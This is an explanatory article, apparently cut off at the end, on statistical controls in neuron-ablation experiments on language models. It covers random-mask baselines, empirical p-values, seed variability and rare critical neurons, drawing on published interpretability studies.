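# Random-mask baselines, seed stability and bootstrap ranking tests in neuron-ablation experiments

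## How a neuron-ablation experiment works and what it can get wrong

Neuron ablation is used to find which parts of a neural network an ability depends on. Researchers switch off some of the network's neurons, run it again and record what it can no longer do. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, where an injury that ruins a patient's speech but spares their arithmetic is evidence that speech depends on the injured region.

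Most current work of this kind uses large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. These models are stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward part, and it outputs one number per token, its activation. Even small models have many neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 229,376 and 350,208 in each of five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

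Other studies ablate attention heads, the parallel units of the attention part, or single rows of a weight matrix. Papers also differ in what they call a neuron. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, use "neuron" for a row of any weight matrix in the layer, and Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, use it for any channel of any such matrix, including those in attention. It therefore helps to check which unit each study ablated before comparing results.

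Practical decisions depend on these experiments. Eswar and colleagues point out that importance scores now guide model pruning, the search for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and edits that make a model refuse harmful requests. These uses all depend on the scores separating important components from unimportant ones, but the usual checks can pass even when the scores fail to do so.

### From scores to a damaged model

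In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly complete version of the experiment on feed-forward neurons. They tested whether language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning depend on different neurons, using 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters.

The experiment starts with calibration data, the prompts used to score the neurons. Han and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", with about a thousand pairs for most tasks. Other teams used far less data. Eswar and colleagues scored weight rows on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, Ji and colleagues used four prompts, and Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used one passage of 30 tokens.

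Next comes the selector, the rule that turns a neuron's behaviour on those prompts into a score. A simple selector takes the neuron's mean activation. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much the neuron contributes to the answer:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. The neuron's score for a pair of prompts is the difference between its two activations multiplied by the gradient. A neuron that outputs 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the altered one, with a gradient of 0.1, scores 0.15. If the model must continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is", a neuron that fires for plural nouns has very different activations on the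 two prompts. But if its output has no influence on the choice of verb, the gradient is near zero and so is the score. The experimenter adds up the scores over all the pairs in the task.

Then the experimenter sorts the neurons by score and takes the top k as the mask, the list of neurons to switch off. Han and colleagues used the top 0.1%, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. There is no agreed cutoff, and the choice changes the result. In one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on tasks in the target domain and by 1.2 points on other tasks. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the larger mask did more damage but was less specific to the domain.

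Last come ablation and measurement. The experimenter runs the model on test questions with the masked neurons switched off. If acc(∅) is the accuracy with nothing ablated and acc(M) the accuracy under mask M, the effect of the mask is

Δ(M) = acc(∅) − acc(M)

The experimenter computes this on the target task, which the neurons supposedly support, and on one or more off-target tasks, which the model should still be able to do. In Han and colleagues' results, masks from one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. They excluded each mask's effect on the task that produced it, because some damage there was certain.

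### What takes the place of a neuron's output

Switching off a neuron means replacing its output with a chosen value, because the next step of the computation still needs a number from it. Researchers usually do this in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the output to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. The third method uses the neuron's value on another input. Researchers call this resample ablation when they draw that input at random, and counterfactual ablation when it is a matched version of the same prompt with the relevant detail changed, as in Han and colleagues' pairs.

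Zero may be an abnormal value for a neuron. If a neuron's output is usually around 3 and almost never 0, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a signal unlike anything in training. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the average activation of English-specific neurons on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, but for every other combination of model and language it was 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations away.

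An ablation can hurt a model in two ways: by removing information, and by giving the model a value it does not normally see. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these deletion and spoofing. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any constant deletes all the information the component had about the input, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that asks for the right name at the end of a sentence. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the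 percentages do not transfer to single neurons, though the mechanism does not depend on a component's size. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, give a similar account for single units in attention heads, most of which have activations centred on zero, while a minority do not.

For feed-forward neurons, the choice of replacement value seems to change the size of an effect much more than its direction. Han and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5-32B with all three kinds of value. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on formal tasks by 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For language neurons, the drops were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points. Accuracy outside the domain always fell by less. Counterfactual values have the largest effect because they come from an altered prompt and push the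 model towards the wrong answer, as well as withholding the right one. A 30-point drop under one kind of ablation is therefore not comparable with a 30-point drop under another. Li and Subramani found that accuracy drops from neuron masks correlated fairly well between zero and mean ablation, at 0.86 and 0.80 for their two attribution methods.

Zero ablation can distort the comparison with random neurons when the selector favours high mean activation. Such a selector picks the neurons whose activations are farthest from zero. A random set mostly has smaller activations, so zeroing it changes the model's internal signals less, and part of the gap in effect between the two sets may be spoofing.

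### Where chance enters

The result of one run depends on at least four draws that could have come out otherwise.

The most obvious source of variation is the choice of random mask. A random mask has the same size as the selected one, but its neurons are drawn at random from a stated pool, and a number called the mask seed determines which ones. A model of 100,000 neurons has about 10^1365 different masks of 500 neurons, and a study with one random mask tests only one of them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which studies attention heads, a single random mask gave a reading of 36.05% on the model Pythia 1B, while eight further draws averaged 8.02%.

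The calibration seed determines which prompts are randomly chosen for the calibration data. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this choice matters more for neurons than for larger components. They took the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, then collected the neurons that made the list for at least half of a task's prompts. In the median case, this recurring group made up 3.9% of a single prompt's list under one attribution method and 4.5% under the other. The figure for attention heads and whole MLP blocks was 88.6% under the first method. Pooling a thousand prompts makes a neuron ranking much more stable, but the single-prompt rankings vary widely, and a stable ranking of attention heads is little evidence that a neuron ranking is stable.

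The choice of test questions also adds noise. A model that gets 80% of 200 questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. On another 200 similar questions, it could easily score between 74% and 86% without any ablation.

Finally, the training seed sets the random starting point of training, so different seeds produce different models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs. A list of particular neurons therefore applies to one trained model. The neurons that do recur may matter more than their small number suggests. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ablated such neurons in five GPT-2 models and saw significant effects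 on the predictions. Broader patterns can also repeat where individual neurons do not. Across Han and colleagues' six models, the mask for a given task mostly damaged the same other tasks.

Papers tend to call all four "seeds". *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) computes variance over three to five calibration seeds, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses mask seeds, and Gurnee and colleagues use training seeds. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists separate seeds for generating the test prompts and for drawing the random masks, which is good practice. Using more seeds of one kind doesn't measure the variation from the others. For example, a thousand random masks show the effects of random damage very well, but not whether a fresh set of calibration prompts would have picked the same neurons.

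### An invented example and its rival explanations

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons. An experimenter scores them on arithmetic prompts, ablates the 500 with the highest scores (0.5% of the total), and then tests the model on 200 arithmetic questions and 200 grammar questions. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50% on arithmetic, the target task, and from 80% to 76% on grammar, the unrelated task.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling an equal number of random neurons in each layer did so in about 3.6%.

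The invented result seems to show that the 500 neurons are responsible for arithmetic. Chance in which questions were sampled cannot explain a loss of 60 correct answers out of 200, but it might explain the grammar result, a net loss of eight. Suppose that 20 grammar questions went from right to wrong and 12 went from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.8 points, so the true drop in grammar accuracy could be zero or nearly 10 points.

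Five other explanations fit the same numbers, and each calls for its own control.

| Rival explanation | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Any 500 neurons would do this much damage | Many random masks of 500 neurons from the whole model |
| Any 500 neurons in those layers would | Matched random masks, with the same number of neurons in each layer |
| The 500 include a few neurons on which the whole model depends | Tests on several off-target tasks |
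| The experimenter picked and tested the neurons on the same questions | Separate questions for choosing and for testing |
| Another calibration sample would have named other neurons | The bootstrap: redraw the calibration prompts many times and rank again |

The explanation by layers is worth considering because selection methods favour particular depths. In Eswar and colleagues' work on weight rows, scores based on weight size picked more rows in later layers, while attribution methods mostly picked rows in the early and middle layers. A random mask drawn from the whole model spreads its damage across layers differently from either.

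In well-documented cases, disabling a few neurons has made a whole model fail. Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.0072% of the total by their count, and accuracy fell to zero on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and code. Zeroing 90 random neurons had little effect, with accuracy on the general-knowledge test going from 71.3% to 70.6%. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while masking three neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. Both teams define neurons broadly, so neither result proves that ordinary feed-forward neurons can be so critical. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in a model of 72 billion parameters, where Han and colleagues' figures imply a few million feed-forward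 neurons at most.

Random masks rarely reveal this problem. Suppose the invented model has five such neurons. A random mask of 500 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.995⁵, about 2.5%, so 39 random masks in 40 would miss them all and do little harm. A selected set that contained them would then look special for the wrong reason. A selector based on activation is quite likely to pick such neurons, since Ji and colleagues found theirs by looking for units that are highly active on every kind of prompt. The 76% on grammar is evidence against the extreme version, in which every ability collapses together, but it does not rule out a milder one, in which the 500 neurons support arithmetic and many other tasks that the experimenter never tried.

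Choosing neurons and testing them on the same questions inflates the result, because the ranking partly reflects chance features of those questions. Several teams guard against this by testing on separate data. Li and Subramani scored neurons on 1,000 prompts and tested on 200 others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) chose units using half of their sentence pairs and tested them on the other half. They ablated units of the signal that passes between layers, not feed-forward neurons.

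The selected neurons may also depend on the calibration sample. Even if the 30-point drop is real, a second sample might yield another 500 neurons whose ablation does equal harm. The claim that arithmetic happens in these 500 in particular would then be wrong.

One study can address all five. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tests the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and uses only the discovery split of the data to choose the top five. It compares them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets that match the chosen heads' layers but exclude the chosen heads. It uses 200 addition problems as the off-target task and a rank correlation across splits to measure how stable the ordering is. The same design could also be applied to feed-forward neurons with the same number of runs, though ranking 100,000 neurons reliably is much harder than ranking 144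 heads.

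## Random neuron sets as a comparison distribution

The first rival explanation for the invented arithmetic result is that ablating any 500 neurons would lower the model's score by about 30 points. An experimenter can check this by ablating many other random sets of 500 and counting how often the score drops at least as much. The effects of these random masks form the comparison distribution. Without it, a 30-point drop is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how much a given model's score will drop when it loses 0.5% of its neurons.

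### The procedure

The comparison takes five steps.

1. Fix the pool, meaning the neurons that a random mask may contain. The simplest pool is every feed-forward neuron in the model, though a narrower one often makes for a fairer comparison.
2. Draw m random masks of the same size as the selected one and record the mask seeds. Random masks may overlap with each other and with the selected set. In the invented model, a random mask of 500 contains 2.5 of the selected neurons on average, which is too few to matter.
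3. Ablate every mask in the same way. The replacement value affects how much damage an ablation does, so using one method for the selected set and another for the random sets would create a gap by itself.
4. Test every damaged model on the same questions, so that no mask gets an easier sample than another.
5. Compute the effect Δ of each random mask and count how many are at least as large as the selected set's. Call this count b.

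The random baseline requires m more runs of the test. With 200 masks and 200 questions, the model must answer 40,000 questions, but the experimenter scores the neurons only once. Papers should report all m effects, because readers cannot recover b from a mean and a standard deviation.

### From a count to a p-value

Suppose the selector is useless, so that its 500 neurons are no different from a random draw. The experimenter then has m + 1 sets of the same kind, one selected and m random, and each is equally likely to have done the most damage. The chance that the selected set comes first is 1/(m + 1), and the chance that it comes first or second is 2/(m + 1). In general, the chance that b or fewer random masks match or beat it is

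p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

This is the empirical p-value. Accuracy on 200 questions changes in steps of half a percentage point, so ties are common. Ties are included in b and so count against the selected set. This can only make p too large, which is the safer error.

The p-value can never be zero, because the selected set is itself one of the possible masks. An experimenter who ablated every possible set of 500 neurons would therefore find at least one that does as much damage as the selected set. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) makes this argument about genetics, where researchers shuffle the data labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give an equally strong result. Many programs reported the p-value as b/m, where b is that count and m is the number of shuffles. This gives zero whenever no shuffle matches the real data.

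The fraction b/m is a reasonable estimate of how often random draws do as well, but using it as a p-value ignores the error in that estimate and so produces too many false positives. At a threshold α, the false positive rate is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 masks and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice what was intended. With three masks, a useless selector gets a "p-value" of zero one time in four. The problem grows with the number of tests. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even though no gene has any real effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove those zeros.

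The smallest p-value an experiment can reach depends only on the number of random masks.

| Random masks | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 10 | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 100 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 200 | 1/201 = 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 = 0.0010 |

A study with three random masks therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however much damage ablating the selected neurons does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that argues for statistical tests of interpretability claims, applies the same formula to comparisons between a trained network and copies with random weights, and notes that 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05.

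A p-value computed from few masks is still valid, but a real effect is easier to miss. Suppose that 1.5% of all possible random masks would do at least as much damage as the selected set. With 20 masks, p falls below 0.05 only if none of them does that much damage, which happens 74% of the time (0.985²⁰). With 200 masks, up to nine can do that much damage, since 10/201 is just under 0.05, so the result is almost always significant.

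The formula also assumes that the draws do not repeat. Repeats make the exact p-value slightly smaller, and Phipson and Smyth give a correction for cases with few possible draws. For 100 draws from 252 possible arrangements, none of them matching, the exact value is 0.0080 instead of 0.0099. Masks of 500 neurons will never repeat in practice, while someone testing a single attention head in GPT-2 small can skip the sampling and ablate all 144 heads.

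### Average, rank and standard deviations

In the invented example, suppose the experimenter draws 200 random masks. About one mask in 40 contains at least one of the model's five critical neurons, so about five of the 200 should. Suppose exactly five do, and they lower arithmetic accuracy by 12, 20, 31, 45 and 60 points. The other 195 lower it by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The selected set lowered it by 30 points.

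Three random masks did at least as much damage as the selected set, so b = 3 and p = 4/201, or 0.02. The random masks caused an average drop of 1.8 points, 28 points less than the selected set did. The standard deviation of all 200 effects is 6.0, which puts the selected set 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the random effects were normally distributed, a value that high would turn up about once in a million draws, but three of the 200 masks reached it.

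These three summaries measure different things, though papers often treat them as interchangeable. The difference from the average measures the size of the effect. The rank, or its p-value, measures how rare such damage is among random masks. The number of standard deviations can substitute for the rank only when the random effects follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution.

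Many papers report only the average across random sets. The random-neuron figure in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* is an average, as is the main comparison in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026), which studies attention heads. In that study, ablating eight selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, against an average of 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Gaps this wide are informative, but an average cannot show whether a few random sets did as much damage as the selected one. In the invented example, three random sets did, although the average was 1.8 points.

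*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows how much results for feed-forward neurons can depend on how the random sets are summarized. For each of 16 Python constructs, such as the "try" statement, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded most to it in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons. Wilam then measured the loss, a measure of prediction error, at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of training, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than zeroing the average random set in the median case, a difference that cuts the probability of the right token by about a third. The selected neurons raised the loss more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but more than every one of 320 random sets for only eight.

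Wilam tested the overall claim with a sign test, which counts the constructs where ablating the selected neurons did more damage than the random average and compares that count with fair coin tosses. The selected neurons did more damage on 14 of 16 constructs, which gives p = 0.002. That is probably a little optimistic, because the constructs share many of their neurons and the 16 results are not independent. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a few very damaging random sets pull the average up, so an ordinary random set would beat it less than half the time. I would trust the general finding that the selected neurons matter more than random ones, but I would be more careful about any one of the eight constructs where they did not beat every random set.

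The average has the practical advantage of stabilizing with few random sets. Wilam's median effect at three stages of training was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.40 nats with 20 random sets per construct, and 0.06, 0.25 and 0.40 with 200. Comparing against the average is a safe way to state how large an effect is, but it is weak evidence that a particular set stands out.

The rank is valid however the random effects are distributed, but it stops rising once the selected set has beaten every random one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components, with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 ranked at the 100th percentile, so each has the same empirical p-value, 1/101, whether it narrowly beat the best random set or beat it tenfold. The rank should therefore be reported with an effect size.

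Standard deviations are safe to use only when the effects of random neuron sets cluster evenly around their mean and the standard deviation stays about the same as the experimenter draws more sets. Wilam decided against standard deviations because the effects were long-tailed and their spread kept growing with more draws.

A fourth statistic is the paired t-test over examples. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses it to compare targeted ablations with matched random controls on 100 examples. This is easy to mistake for a test against random masks, but it treats the examples as the random sample and the masks as fixed. A small p-value means that the gap would probably persist on new text with the same masks, but a different random mask might have closed it, however many examples were tested.

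### A formal test on circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives the clearest formal version of the comparison. The paper tests circuits made of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, not individual neurons. Four of the circuits came from earlier research on small models. Two of those are in GPT-2 small, where one picks the right name at the end of a sentence and the other completes a date range with a year later than the first. The third, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, and the fourth fills in variable names in Python documentation.

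For each candidate circuit, they built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each reached the required size. They knocked out the candidate and each random circuit, and measured how far each knockout moved the model's score. The candidate wins a comparison if its knockout moves the score further. The null hypothesis was that the candidate beats at most 90% of random circuits. If the true figure is exactly 90%, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success probability of 0.9, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects the null only if the candidate wins at least 96 comparisons.

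This test also needs at least 29 draws to reject the null at the 0.05 level. A candidate that beats all n random circuits gets the smallest possible p-value, 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for n = 28 and 0.047 for n = 29.

The binomial and empirical p-values are not comparable. A candidate that beats all 100 random circuits gets 0.0099 from the empirical formula and about 0.00003 from the binomial test. The binomial value is strong evidence that the candidate beats more than 90% of random circuits, but it does not mean that only three random circuits in 100,000 would do as well. With 100 draws, both tests happen to allow up to four random circuits that match the candidate at the 0.05 level. With many thousands of draws, a candidate would have to beat about 95% of random circuits to pass the empirical test, but only slightly more than 90% to pass the binomial test.

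Shi and colleagues used the same method to test sufficiency and partial necessity. To test sufficiency, they kept only the circuit, knocked out everything else, and checked how closely the result matched the full model. The two GPT-2 circuits matched it significantly better than random circuits 90% of the size of the full model, and the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size. To test partial necessity, they knocked out the circuit. Knocking out each of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. All but the Python documentation circuit also beat random circuits drawn from the full model.

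They then made the random circuits larger. For the two GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when they replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. This is probably because a model whose activations all come from the altered prompt gives its answer to that prompt. In the name task, the altered prompt contains different people, so the model's output barely favours either of the two original names. Knocking out only the circuit leaves a mixture of signals from both prompts, which can push the model towards the wrong name.

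Shi and colleagues concluded that knock-out damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. Their test needs only one damage score per set, so it also works for feed-forward neurons once the sampling of paths is changed. With neurons too, a larger mask may do less damage under counterfactual ablation, so random masks should be the same size as the selected one.

### What a rejection means

A small p-value means that the selected set is not an ordinary draw from this pool, given this type of ablation and these questions. It does not show that the neurons implement the ability.

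Geneticists had a similar problem when they tested whether groups of related genes differ between, for example, patients and healthy people. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguishes competitive tests, which compare a group with all the other genes, from self-contained tests, which compare it with a fixed standard. The random-mask test is competitive, so the 500 neurons that do the arithmetic could fail it if the model is so fragile that losing any 500 neurons lowers its score by 30 points.

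They also warn that a competitive test usually treats genes as independent. Expression levels within a group of genes tend to rise and fall together, so the p-values can be far too small. Neurons may pose a similar problem, because a selector often picks neurons that fire together. Removing a coordinated group could do more damage than removing 500 scattered neurons, even if the group has no special connection to arithmetic. In the invented example, the three random masks that matched the selected set did so because they contained critical neurons, and the selected set could have reached 30 points for the same reason.

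A set can also pass as a whole when many of its members do nothing. Shi and colleagues removed about half the connections from the date circuit and about 20% from the name circuit, and both matched the full model as well as before. In a separate test, they knocked out each circuit and checked whether the model's performance was still statistically related to its original performance. It was for three of the four circuits, so those three did not contain everything the model used for the task.

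Stronger evidence comes from changing a component's output to one that should produce a specific new answer. Li and colleagues gave a model prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. For one ordering of the symbols, ablating a single attention head removed 91% of this effect, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layer. They then replaced the head's output with its average from prompts with the opposite counts, and the preference shifted by nearly the full expected amount in both directions. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause this shift. This method would also work for feed-forward neurons, given pairs of prompts like Han and colleagues'.

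A large p-value is also hard to interpret. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change little because the others compensate. Neurons that contribute to arithmetic can therefore look no more important than a random set.

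## How few random seeds can mislead

A comparison with one random mask depends partly on which mask the seed produced. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu measured this effect by repeating a control first run with a single mask seed. The study covers attention heads in three models with 128 or 256 heads each.

The models had to continue a repeated pattern. Each test sequence contained two random tokens side by side, A and B, and ended with a second A, so the correct next token was B. With no heads ablated, Pythia 1B got 81 of 2,000 sequences right (4.05%). When Xu ablated the 11 heads whose attention best fitted the pattern, it got none right. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of heads in each layer, chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 36.05% with the original seed, but averaged 8.02% with eight more seeds.

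| Model | Nothing ablated | Original seed | Mean of eight more seeds | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85% to 15.60% |

On Pythia 1B, a single seed could have supported very different conclusions. The mask that gave 0.65% accuracy removed the ability almost as completely as ablating the chosen heads did, which would have made the choice of heads look worthless. The masks that gave 28.30% and 36.05% raised accuracy to several times its normal level. A mask that left accuracy near 4% would have looked like a harmless control. Elsewhere in the study, the single random set used as the control for a smaller circuit of three heads did look harmless, with an accuracy of 4.40% on Pythia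 1B.

Eight seeds were also too few to estimate the average reliably. The 28.30% mask accounts for most of the rise, since the other seven averaged 5.1%, close to the undamaged model's accuracy. Adding the original seed to the eight moves the mean from 8.0% to 11.1% and the standard deviation from 8.2 to about 12 points. Xu looked for a cause by ablating suspect heads from the 36.05% mask on their own, but none raised accuracy by a comparable amount. Taking those heads out of the mask did not remove the effect, and Xu found no consistent mechanism.

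On OLMo 1B, any of the nine seeds would have led to the same conclusion. The undamaged model got 20 sequences right. It got between 15 and 39 right with the nine random masks, and one right with the chosen heads ablated.

OLMoE falls between the two, and it shows how easily people can find an explanation for the result of a single random draw. In the main comparison, masking one random set of four heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, nearly as much as masking the chosen four. Xu attributes this to layers full of other heads that help with the task. That may be right, but one draw isn't enough to tell whether the layers or bad luck caused the drop. The seed check used nine random masks that were at least as large, and accuracy didn't fall below 3.85% with any of them.

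Xu considers one seed adequate when the random mask has a small effect in the expected direction, and at least five necessary when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. This is a sensible way to flag suspicious results, but it makes the decision to run more seeds depend on the first draw. A researcher whose first mask on Pythia 1B scored 4% would have had no reason to draw another. Five seeds may not be enough either. If two masks in nine raise accuracy as much as they did here, five seeds will miss all such masks more than a quarter of the time.

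Eleven heads are 9% of Pythia 1B's total, and a single head can have a large effect. A mask of 500 feed-forward neurons out of 100,000 instead combines many small contributions, so most random neuron masks do similar damage. The variation comes mainly from the few masks that happen to include a neuron critical to the model.

### Rare masks with large effects

The invented model in the previous sections had five critical neurons. Suppose instead that 10 of its 100,000 neurons are indispensable. The chance that a random mask of 500 contains at least one of them rises from 2.5% to

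1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%

Three random masks miss all ten neurons 86% of the time (0.995³⁰). It takes about 60 masks to have a 95% chance of drawing a mask that includes at least one of the ten.

Suppose also that an ordinary random mask lowers accuracy by 1 point and a mask with an indispensable neuron lowers it by 40. The true average drop is then 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 8.4. An experimenter with three masks will usually see three drops of 1 point and conclude that random damage is small and consistent. About 13% of the time, one of the three masks will include an indispensable neuron, and the average drop will be 14 points with a standard deviation of 22.5. No sample of three gives an average near 2.9.

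The selected set lowered accuracy by 30 points. Compared with three harmless random masks, it looks 30 times as damaging as chance, but one random mask in 20 would do more damage.

Larger random masks are more likely to include an indispensable neuron. A mask of 5,000 neurons, 5% of the model, has a 40% chance of containing at least one of the ten indispensable neurons. If the model had only one such neuron, an average of one in 20 masks of that size would still contain it.

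Wilam used random masks of this relative size, each covering 7,373 feed-forward neurons. At the two later training checkpoints, a few masks hit neurons that the model relied on heavily, so the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more masks.

When the effects of random masks have a long tail, most small samples contain no extreme mask, so their standard deviation is too low, and it jumps when one appears. An effect expressed in standard deviations would then tend to look larger with 20 random sets than with 200, even if the model and the selected neurons are the same.

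Wilam's comparison with the random mean does not use the standard deviation. Taking the median over the 16 constructs also helps, because one or two distorted random means barely change it. The number of constructs above the random mean hardly depended on the number of random sets. At the three checkpoints, it was 13, 14 and 14 of 16 with 20 sets, and 12, 14 and 14 with 200.

Claims about a single construct need many more masks. The selected neurons did more damage than all 320 random sets for 2 of the 16 constructs at the first checkpoint and for 8 at each of the later two. Wilam applied the Holm correction, which limits false positives when a study runs several tests. With 16 tests, it requires the smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The smallest p-value possible with 320 random sets is 1/321, or about 0.003115, which is just under that limit, and all the constructs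 that beat every random set passed. With 200 random sets, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.005, and no construct could have passed.

### Intervals from three, five and ten masks

When random effects cluster evenly around their mean, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for the true average:

mean ± t × s / √m

Here m is the number of random masks, s is the standard deviation of their effects, and t is a multiplier that grows as m shrinks, to allow for the error in s. The value of t is 4.30 for three masks, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The interval therefore extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three masks, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

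Suppose three random masks, each removing 500 neurons, lower accuracy by 0, 1 and 5 points. The mean drop is 2 points and the standard deviation is 2.6, so the 95% t-interval for the mean drop runs from about −4.6 to 8.6 points. From these three masks, the experimenter cannot tell whether removing 500 random neurons typically raises accuracy, has no effect or lowers it by 8 points.

A standard deviation estimated from only a few masks is imprecise. With three masks, the estimate can easily be as low as a sixth of the true value or as high as nearly twice it. With ten, it usually falls between about half and one and a half times the true value. When a paper reports "mean ± standard deviation over three seeds", readers may wrongly treat the standard deviation as known.

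An interval for the average also doesn't show whether the selected set lies outside the range of individual random masks, which is what most ablation studies are meant to test. Individual masks vary more than their average does. Under the same assumption, a selected set stands out at the 0.05 level only if its effect is at least t × √(1 + 1/m) standard deviations from the random mean, or 5.0 standard deviations with three masks. In the example with drops of 0, 1 and 5 points, the selected neurons would have to lower accuracy by more than 15 points.

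| Random masks | 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Distance at which a selected set stands out, in standard deviations | Chance of missing every mask with an indispensable neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | 5.0 | 86% |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 3.0 | 78% |
| 10 | ±0.7 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 20 | ±0.5 | 2.1 | 37% |
| 60 | ±0.3 | 2.0 | 5% |

The two middle columns assume roughly normal effects, and the last column uses the invented model with ten indispensable neurons. Using ten masks instead of three fixes most of the problem with the average but does little about the tail.

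### A hundred prompts and one mask

A small p-value from a paired t-test over prompts applies only to the masks that the study tested. To show that selection beats chance, a study needs many random masks, because the randomly drawn mask is the unit of replication. Measuring 100 plants in one fertilized field and 100 in one unfertilized field shows a lot about those two fields but very little about fertilizer, since the fields may differ for other reasons.

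The error in the measured gap between a selected mask and the random average has roughly two parts:

variance ≈ σ²(masks) / m + σ²(prompts) / n

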